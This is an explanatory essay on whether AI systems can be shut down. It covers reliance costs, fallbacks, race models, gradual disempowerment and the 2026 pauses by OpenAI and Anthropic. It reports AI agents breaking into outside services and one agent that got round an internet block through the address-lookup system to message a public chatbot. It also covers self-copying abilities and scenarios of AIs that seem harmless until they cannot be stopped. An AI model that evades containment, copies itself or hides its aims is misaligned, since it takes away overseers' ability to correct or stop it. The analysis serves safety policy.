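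Even the general lag may be longer than four months. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5 from August 2025 and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro from November, which puts it five to eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it warns that the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies that may degrade their performance.

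An average lag is also a poor guide to the newest closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. So for a few months, withdrawing the most capable model removes abilities that no downloadable model has. It might even lengthen the lag, because developers of open-weight models can train them on closed models' answers and would lose that material.

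Models with the same score can also behave differently. An open-weight model as capable as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack might lack its unusual persistence. Stopping a model can permanently remove a danger that comes from that model's own tendencies. But if the danger comes from a general ability, such as finding flaws in software, stopping one model only delays it until others gain that ability.

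### Copies that spread by themselves

A sufficiently capable model might copy itself without anyone deciding to publish its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on the abilities they would need to do this, and their success rates in controlled settings rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions against assuming that models would do as well in the real world, where they might meet defences that a test leaves out.

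A model may also do well on each separate task and still rarely complete the whole process, because the chances multiply, as they do for the five conditions of a shutdown. If copying itself took five steps, a model that succeeded at each step 60% of the time would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. If it succeeded at each step 90% of the time, that figure would be 59%. Steady progress on the steps could therefore make the overall success rate rise quickly, although operators would have a chance to notice the failed attempts along the way.

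The strongest reason to think that developers and governments will keep some ability to shut down AI is that it depends on hardware. Companies train the largest models in a small number of data centres that are easy to see and need huge amounts of electricity, so a government can find them and cut their power. Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, but running thousands of agents at once still takes a lot. An escaped model on a few rented servers would have trouble repeating an attack that used about 700 agents, unless it could obtain much more computing power without anyone noticing. Because AI depends on hardware, some proposals would also build controls into the chips.

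The advantage weakens over time, because developers learn to reach a given level of capability with less computing power. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4, a closed model released roughly six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about one eighty-sixth of the 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. It labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, and Grok 4's training may have been unusually inefficient, since GPT-5 scored slightly higher with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. But Kimi K2.5 also came within two points of GPT-5's score with about an eleventh of the computing power.

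## How reliance on AI raises the cost of stopping it

Even a switch that reaches every copy of a model is useful only if people can tolerate the disruption of using it. That disruption depends largely on what people can still do without the system, and their ability to do without it can shrink for years without anybody deciding that it should.

A hypothetical benefits office has 200 clerks who each decide 50 claims a day, or 10,000 in all. The office hands the decisions to an AI system. It dismisses nobody, but it doesn't replace the fifth of its clerks who leave each year. After five years, 66 clerks remain, their manual is out of date, and landlords and hospitals have built software that relies on getting decisions within minutes. The director can still switch the AI off at any time, but the remaining clerks could decide only 3,300 claims a day, so a shutdown of four working weeks would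 leave 134,000 claims undecided. In the first month of the new system, the same shutdown would have left almost none.

Each decision to delegate a task made sense when the office took it. The office's old way of doing the task then lapsed, and other organisations came to depend on the new way. The decline was fastest in the first year, when 40 clerks left, but a shutdown still looked easy because 160 remained. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can keep the authority to stop an AI system after they have lost any workable alternative to it. The director is now in that position.

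### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose an operator can stop a system at a cost C, or let it run with a probability p of a disaster that would cost L. Letting it run has an expected loss of p × L, so stopping is the better choice when p × L is greater than C. The threshold is therefore

p* = C / L.

If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a shutdown $50 billion (both figures are invented), the operator should stop the system once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.5%. If reliance on the system raises the cost of stopping it to $500 billion, the threshold rises to 5%.

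With a higher threshold, the operator needs stronger evidence. Suppose the operator gives a system a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the disaster, and then a monitor raises an alarm. To justify a shutdown at the 0.5% threshold, the alarm must be about five times as likely with a dangerous system as with a harmless one. At 5%, it must be more than 50 times as likely. AI monitoring may fall far short of that. In EleutherAI's model, a check on observed misbehaviour flagged nearly 90% of the bad worlds but also about two thirds of the good ones, so it was less than one and a half times as likely to flag a bad world as a good one.

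The cost of stopping can also rise faster than the danger. In the table, the probability of disaster grows by 50% each year while the cost of stopping doubles. The disaster would cost $10 trillion in any year.

| Year | Probability of disaster | Expected loss from continuing | Cost of stopping | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | $80 billion | $50 billion | 0.5% | Stop |
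| 1 | 1.2% | $120 billion | $100 billion | 1% | Stop |
| 2 | 1.8% | $180 billion | $200 billion | 2% | Continue |
| 3 | 2.7% | $270 billion | $400 billion | 4% | Continue |

The system becomes more dangerous every year, but reliance on it grows faster, so the case for stopping it disappears after year 1. An operator who waits until year 3 for better evidence of the danger may get that evidence and still be right, by this rule, to let the system run. If the danger grew faster than the reliance, the case for stopping would strengthen over time. Nobody has measured either rate for a real system.

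The rule ignores the chance that a shutdown fails to prevent the disaster. If a shutdown works only 59% of the time, as in the earlier example of five conditions that each hold nine times in ten, a threshold of 5% rises to about 8.5%. People may also disagree about the size of L. Someone who counts human extinction as the disaster might set L at $1,000 trillion or refuse to put a price on it. At $1,000 trillion, a shutdown costing $500 billion is worth it once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.05%. By that estimate, reliance on AI hardly changes what an operator should do. It may still make the operator much less willing to stop the AI, because the cost of stopping is certain and immediate, while experts disagree about the probability of extinction.

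### How a society could lose the ability to turn back

The best-known account of this process across a whole society is *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). It consists of two stories, both of which assume that developers have not learned to make AI systems try to do what people want. In the first, AI is better at reaching goals that people can measure than goals they can't. For example, it can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and raise reported life satisfaction more easily than help people live well. Companies, police forces and legislatures hand more and more of their work to such systems. Their figures improve and many people get richer for a while, so there may be no point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Some states might slow their adoption of AI, but Christiano expects them to fall behind quickly in wealth and military power.

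In the second story, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. While they depend on human goodwill, their best strategy is to be useful and seem harmless. Once society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together, they have more to gain from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to behave well. Christiano expects the collapse to come during another crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack.

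Shutting down all AI would be a deliberate correlated automation failure, because hospitals and power stations lose the same systems whether those systems break down or somebody switches them off. People would therefore become unable to survive a shutdown at roughly the same point as they become unable to recover from the failure in Christiano's story. He says that only an explicit, large-scale effort to reduce dependence on machines would protect people from such a failure, and that this might be very expensive.

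*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) lists five obstacles to taking back control from AI once people see the problem. Of these, dependency most directly increases what people would lose by stopping AI. Clarke compares AI to electricity. If researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would look for ways to modify the grid and for mistakes in the research, but they would be unlikely to give electricity up. People would also lose skills. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, closing most medical and law schools would save money, but nobody could then train human replacements quickly.

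Clarke's other obstacles affect different parts of the decision. People may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, which keeps their estimate of p low. Companies that profit from the systems lobby against restrictions, and anyone who stops alone bears the losses while competitors carry on. The systems may also resist being switched off, which would make a shutdown less likely to succeed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that dependency and opposition from the systems are the main reasons he expects a society to get stuck.

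Clarke supports his list with two historical examples. Farming fed more people than hunting and gathering could, so after some generations a farming community couldn't go back without starving, and it had probably forgotten some of the necessary skills. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe had good reason to buy guns from the British, because tribes without them were devastated in the Musket Wars. But the tribes paid partly in land, and collectively they lost control of the country.

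He calls this evidence far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the same pressures didn't trap anyone. The phase-out of CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, may be one. Industry depended on them, but governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and manufacturers developed substitutes that made it cheaper to stop using CFCs.

### Whether gradual disempowerment needs disobedient AI

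In Christiano's stories, people lose control to systems that pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if each system does what its designers intended. Economies, cultures and states have mostly served human interests because they needed people to work, buy, vote and fight. As AI takes over these roles, that need disappears. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think than one funded by taxes on their work. The losses reinforce one another, since people with less economic power also have less political influence to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

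The change might begin well before AI works by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win on efficiency and their human members leave important judgements to the AI, economically important work can drift away from human values even though a human still approves it. The study looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found a severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users rated the riskier conversations more highly. This rate measures risk within single conversations, so it offers little evidence about whole economies.

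Tom Davidson, who forecast the three-year takeoff described earlier, is unconvinced. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) argues that the most convincing versions of the story either involve misaligned AI after all or end with a few humans holding power. If AI systems gave honest advice and carried out instructions, the people in charge would see what was happening and could correct it. A co-author of the original paper replied that an AI in government would serve the institution rather than its nominal head. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in it. Another commenter objected that kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France fought to keep theirs and were executed.

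The AI in Davidson's objection is obedient and gives honest advice, so it is less likely to need shutting down, but shutting it down would be no less disruptive. The benefits office in the example would have the same backlog if its AI were perfectly obedient and the director had to stop it because hackers had stolen the password. Davidson also expects people to notice and respond, but that depends on how disruptive a response would be by then, which is the difficulty in years 2 and 3 of the table.

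Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He instead expects people to organise, fight and sometimes reverse the trend, perhaps long before the technology reaches the feared level.

This is a fair criticism of scenarios that simply extend current trends. Early opposition may keep reliance low and limit the disruption a shutdown would cause, but opposition that comes after people have lost the old skills faces the full disruption. Some opposition will also be to shutting AI down, because people can organise to keep a system they have come to like. Jedlička includes attachment and lock-in among the forces that could change the course of events.

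### Committing before the risks are known

Economists have long studied decisions that are hard to reverse. If waiting brings information, keeping a choice open has value, and committing early gives up that value. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, but industries that have already adopted the technology may find it hard to go back. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

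They find, seemingly paradoxically, that faster progress is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Suppose that adopting a year early would bring $20 billion, with a 10% chance of a disaster at the end of that year. At today's productivity, early adoption would add $180 billion to the damage, an expected loss of $18 billion, so it is just worthwhile. If productivity instead doubled during the year, the added damage would be $360 billion and the expected loss $36 billion. The benefit would rise only to about $29 billion, because it builds up while productivity is still growing, so it would be better to wait.

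The argument for waiting assumes that people learn how safe the technology is while they wait. In the model, time without a disaster is a sign of safety. That is reasonable for misuse by criminals, who have no reason to hold back, but much less so for an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because until then it would cause no more disasters than a safe one.

In this model, unregulated firms adopt AI too fast if they don't bear all the damage they may cause to others. A uniform rule helps but usually isn't enough, because industries differ in how dangerous AI is and how hard it is to stop using it. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises the tentative policy advice as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular industries. For example, a hospital might have to wait longer to adopt it than an advertising agency.

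The economist Joshua Gans (2024) argues for making AI adoption easier to reverse, as insurance against unwelcome side effects. He says this may require changes to institutions and infrastructure. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, presents his argument and recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can discover harms while they can still limit them. Small experiments should work well for finding errors in a system, but they are bad at revealing how much harder dependence makes it to stop. A trial in one branch of the benefits office would leave practised clerks in all the others, so staff could easily switch it off but would learn little about how hard it would be to switch off the finished system.

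### What withdrawing AI has cost so far

In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT for about four weeks after Italy's data protection authority acted against the service. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

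Many of the programmers may have recovered by finding a way back to ChatGPT rather than by managing without it, since Italians' use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose significantly. In an emergency, a shutdown that people could avoid so easily would cause little disruption because they would still be using the AI. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and these programmers had all learned their trade without it.

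Skills can fade quickly once people work with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

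The study covered 1,443 patients and wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the decline. If the effect is real, doctors at a hospital that switched the AI off would miss adenomas in about six more patients per hundred than they did before the hospital had it, at least until they regained their skill.

People may also resist losing a system for reasons unrelated to their work. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users who were attached to GPT-4o's manner protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The replacement was more capable, so the loss of useful work can't explain the protests. OpenAI faced no emergency and might have refused to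 restore the model if it had, but the episode shows that a small group with a strong attachment can delay a withdrawal by half a year.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a much larger test, because Anthropic cut off all customers' access to the model for about 18 days. But it is a poor guide to the effects of stopping a model that people depend on. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the government's order, so hardly anyone could have reorganised their work around it, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. The same order a year later might have been far more disruptive.

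The Pentagon's removal of Claude from its classified networks takes six months. Staff there had built the system into their work, and the Pentagon presumably needs most of that time to test the replacement, adapt the software around it and retrain people. If officials discovered a dangerous fault on the first day, they would have to choose between accepting six months of risk and stopping the system suddenly without those preparations.

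In nearly all of these cases, people could switch to another model or had only recently started using the one they lost. None of them shows how disruptive it would be to stop all of a developer's models, let alone all frontier AI. Faults also provide evidence, because they stop a system at a time nobody chose. In early 2024, GPT-4 began producing nonsense, and OpenAI took seven hours to fix it. Most users could wait that long, but a hospital that relied on a model to set doses of medicine could not.

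### Fallbacks

A fallback is a weaker AI system, other software or a group of trained people that can take over when an AI system stops. It doesn't have to do everything the AI did. Suppose 80% of the benefits office's claims are renewals. A simple program could pay these claimants last month's amount and leave corrections for later. The remaining 2,000 claims a day would be new, and 40 practised clerks could decide them. The office could then stop its AI for weeks without a backlog if it kept a fifth of its original staff.

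In the earlier example, a fallback that cuts the cost of stopping by four fifths, from $500 billion to $100 billion, lowers the threshold from 5% to 1%. The same reduction would make stopping the better choice in every year in the table. In year 3, for example, the threshold would be 0.8%, well below the 2.7% probability of disaster.

These figures also give a rough value for a fallback. Suppose an alarm puts the probability of disaster at 3%. Without a fallback, the operator's best choice is to keep the system running, at an expected loss of $300 billion. With a fallback, the operator can stop the system at a cost of $100 billion, which saves $200 billion. If such an alarm came once every 20 years on average, the fallback would be worth having as long as it cost less than $10 billion a year.

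For many uses, the easiest fallback is the previous model. For example, a company might use an AI model to watch for hackers, and the developer might learn that copies of this model are helping to plan an attack. The developer could send the company's requests to an older model, using instructions adapted in advance, while the company called in security staff to watch more closely. Continuous progress makes this easier because the previous model is only a little worse than the current one.

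Going back to an older model helps less if the fault is an old one. A model may share training data, and therefore faults, with its predecessors, so the developer may have to go back several generations to find one it trusts. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, a year-old model can handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest one can. Customers who have reorganised their work around the newest model may find the old one useless. If all of the developer's models have to stop, the fallback has to be another company's model, ordinary software or people.

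### Retained skills and shutdown drills

People can serve as a fallback only if they stay in practice. The Polish doctors had long experience, yet their results without AI may have worsened within months. The obvious remedy is to work regularly without the system, although the study didn't test this. In the benefits office, 40 clerks who decided claims by hand one day a week would handle 2,000 of the 50,000 claims that arrive in that time, or 4%. The office would give up a small part of what it saves through AI, and the clerks would have a reason to keep the manual up to date. Their decisions would also provide an independent check on the AI's.

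Drills can show whether a fallback works. American hospitals run their emergency generators under load every month, because a generator that has sat idle for years may not start in a blackout. An AI operator could similarly switch the system off for a day to see what breaks and measure the disruption. A drill would also reveal systems that the operator didn't know depended on the AI. Most organisations seem far from running such drills, since few in the Kiteworks survey had even a tested way to stop a running agent.

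Short drills, though, make a long shutdown look less harmful than it would be. People can postpone difficult work for a day, knowing that the system will be back tomorrow. In the benefits office with 66 clerks and no simple program, a one-day drill would leave 6,700 claims undecided, which staff might clear with overtime. The four-week shutdown would leave 20 times as many, and by then the delays would be causing problems for the landlords and hospitals waiting for decisions. An operator who wants to know how much harm a long shutdown would do has to run a long drill, in at least one department, and accept some real damage from it.

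### Who pays for the fallback

An operator may have little reason to pay for any of this, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose that stopping an AI system would cost a firm $2 billion and might prevent a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The firm can't lose more than it is worth, say $100 billion. Stopping is then worthwhile for the world once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.02%, but worthwhile for the firm only once it exceeds 2%. A fallback that cut the firm's cost of stopping by four fifths would lower the firm's threshold to 0.4%, but the firm would still run risks that everyone else would want it to avoid.

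The firm also saves money every year by having no fallback, and competition with other firms will make this tempting. Acemoglu and Lensman describe this problem in cases where firms don't bear all the damage, and their remedies apply here too. A government could require fallbacks where a sudden stop would endanger lives, as it requires backup power in hospitals, but not where students use AI as a tutor. Operators would then pass the cost on to their customers. Alternatively, the government could tax the use of AI in work that has no tested fallback, and firms could choose whether to pay the tax or maintain a fallback, whichever is cheaper.

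No single operator can maintain some fallbacks alone. Only developers can keep older models ready, and to do so they must reserve computing power they could otherwise sell. If a thousand hospitals all planned to switch to the same rival developer's model, that developer would need enough spare capacity to serve them at once, and no individual hospital has a reason to pay for that. Similarly, if hospitals came to need far fewer doctors, a government that wanted enough of them for a long shutdown would have to keep paying to train more than hospitals wanted to employ.

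## Why operators weaken safeguards and put off stopping

A developer can also save money by neglecting protections other than fallbacks. Monitoring uses computing power, strict stopping rules delay new products, and any stop gives rivals time to catch up, so even a developer that understands the danger may loosen its safeguards or put off stopping.

### A race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

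A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team has no reason to compete as long as

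s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ / e, up to the maximum of 1. If it takes more care than that, the second team will cut its own precautions and overtake it. With e = 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Continuous progress tends to keep Δ small, because rivals can copy each small improvement or find it themselves before anyone gets far ahead. The best open-weight models, for instance, have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. In this model, the leader can then take fewer precautions without being overtaken, even though gradual progress may give developers more time to take them.

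Gradual progress may also reduce enmity (e), because a company that comes second can still sell a product that is nearly as good, whereas the model has a single finish line. If the lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 while e falls from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety level drops from 0.4 to 0.2. It would stay at 0.4 only if e fell to 0.25. Nobody has measured e for real companies, so we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

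More teams and more information usually make the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster according to the model's formulas, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the gap in capability between the top two is usually smaller. In this example, it averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Information is harmful because a team has a reason to take more risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. In that case, adding teams makes the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. Reducing enmity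 always lowers the risk. For two fully informed teams, the risk falls from 42% at e = 1 to 23% at e = 0.5.

A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* objects that teams need some safety for their systems to work at all. This is true of faults that customers notice, since an agent that deletes its users' files won't sell. It is much less true of shutdown, because a missing monitor on a research run causes the developer no problems until it is needed.

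Competition can also improve safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. If precautions attract staff and customers, they aren't purely a handicap, contrary to the race model. Amodei concedes that commercial pressure in the other direction is very real.

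### Gains for the operator, losses for others

Real developers bear only part of the damage from a disaster they cause, whereas the race model assumes it is as bad for them as for anyone else. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI gained whatever it learned from running these agents, while other organisations had to deal with the break-ins.

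Because a company can't lose more than it is worth, it may gain by repeatedly putting off a stop. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion can earn $2 billion by running a system that may be unsafe for another month. Doing so carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would ruin the company and do far more damage to everyone else. The company's own expected loss is $1.3 billion, so it gains $0.7 billion on average by waiting, and it faces the same choice the next month. If it waits every month for a year, the chance of disaster is about 1.2%.

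Anthropic was worth roughly $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had gone public on 19 November. A valuable company has more to lose from a disaster than a small one, so it has reason to be careful, but its shareholders also expect growth.

Employees face a similar imbalance. When someone orders a stop, colleagues can see the delay, but if the stop prevents a disaster, nobody may ever find out. OpenAI's new rule for doubtful alarms helps because responders no longer have to justify the delay.

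### Many small exceptions

An operator need never decide to give up its shutdown option. It may instead let one test run without the usual monitor, install a copy on one customer's private network, and leave one credential valid for longer than it should be. Suppose that an operator grants 20 such exceptions, and that each adds a 2% chance of losing the ability to stop the system. The chance of losing it is then

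1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Whoever approves an exception weighs a definite benefit against a 2% risk of losing the ability to shut the AI down, and may reasonably accept that risk each time. Later exceptions look slightly better than earlier ones because each adds less to the total risk. After 19 exceptions, there is already a 32% chance that the operator has lost this ability, and the twentieth raises it by only 1.4 percentage points.

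An operator could avoid this by limiting the total risk. A ceiling of 10% would allow five exceptions, which together carry a risk of 9.6%, and staff would have to cancel one before granting a sixth. But nobody can estimate such risks to the nearest percentage point, and the risks aren't independent. A missing monitor and a credential that never expires may each be harmless alone, but an unmonitored agent that has such a credential is more dangerous. Even a rough list would show an operator how many exceptions are in force at once.

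Company policies can change in the same piecemeal way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, went through eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. One lengthened the interval between full model evaluations from three months to six. Another dropped a commitment to define in advance the tests for the next level of danger. A third exempted one security standard from having to protect against sophisticated insiders. The latest lets Anthropic limit access to the complete version of its risk reports to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it.

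Anthropic gives a plausible reason for each of these changes. For example, it found that a three-month cycle left its teams too little time to improve their tests. Other revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that let the trust overseeing the company request outside reviews. The list therefore isn't evidence of a steady decline. But Anthropic justifies each change separately and doesn't estimate their combined effect.

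### When nothing goes wrong

People find it easier to grant another exception when the previous ones did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). After some space shuttle flights, engineers found damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design didn't allow for any. The shuttle came home safely each time, so engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On 28 January 1986, a seal failed in the cold, causing the shuttle Challenger to break apart shortly after launch and killing all seven people on board.

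Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that the people involved had changed what they regarded as normal, one flight at a time, rather than knowingly breaking the rules to meet a schedule. When engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching in such cold weather, they were arguing against a standard of acceptable risk that they had helped to set.

Safe flights were weak evidence for that standard, even though they seemed to confirm it. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

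On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's agents were allowed to continue even though responders knew what the agents were doing. That decision fits Vaughan's description of normalisation. Staff had seen agents break rules for weeks, and as far as they knew, nobody had been harmed. But OpenAI has not explained the decision, so normalisation is only a plausible guess.

OpenAI's later conduct is better documented. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the company's block on internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent found that the system for looking up web addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to pass messages to a public chatbot. It first got the chatbot to name the capital of France, then sent 18 questions related to its task.

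Monitoring caught this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Confusion followed about whether it should have, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgment. Under OpenAI's own rule from August, they had 30 minutes if the alert was of the most severe kind. An automatic stop can evidently make people slower to act if they assume it has worked.

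OpenAI permanently stopped training that model, even though the model's training had already penalised the behaviour, and paused work on its other leading models. Because the agent did no known damage, OpenAI could instead have treated the episode as proof that its monitoring was good enough.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the commitment covered both developing and releasing models. Anthropic dropped the commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

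Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence services. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

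Anthropic's central argument is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If the careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This would be a good argument if the pausing company were more careful than its rivals, but every company can believe that of itself.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them.

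The first promise closely resembles the leader's best strategy in the race model, where a team takes as much care as its lead allows. The second applies when everyone is already careful. Neither covers a close race with at least one careless rival, where the model predicts the least safety, and continuous progress makes a close finish likely. Since April 2026 Anthropic has stated in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances too, and in the current version that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but nothing obliges it to.

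Even in the two situations it covers, the policy depends on difficult judgements. The threshold for a highly capable model includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up is too uncertain to show whether the company has crossed that threshold.

OpenAI had already made its commitments depend on its rivals' behavior in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If two companies had clauses like this, each could respond to the other's cuts with a slightly smaller cut. Armstrong and colleagues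 describe such a ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions a little at a time in response to the others.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word by withdrawing its commitment to pause. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change before it had to choose between keeping the promise and keeping up with its rivals. It could also have kept the promise in name by writing easy requirements for the higher danger levels, which it says would have undermined the policy's intent. Still, a commitment to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment because it expected to be in that situation.

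### The pauses of 2026

Later in the year, both companies paused some of their work, although no published commitment required it. The table lists the main pauses. Pretraining is the earlier, longer stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Reinforcement learning is the later stage, in which it learns from rewards for its results.

| When | Developer | What stopped | What continued | Length |
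|---|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Runs that met new security controls | Varied by run |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks |
| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days at most |
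| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects, existing products | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and a significant number of Astra projects had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

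OpenAI says these measures involved "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen less burdensome measures. The new monitoring continued after the pause ended, so in this case OpenAI had stronger safeguards after the incident than before.

The September pause was broader but shorter. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In its own account, OpenAI links the decision to the agent that got around the internet block on 20 September. The company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and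 said it expected to pause again.

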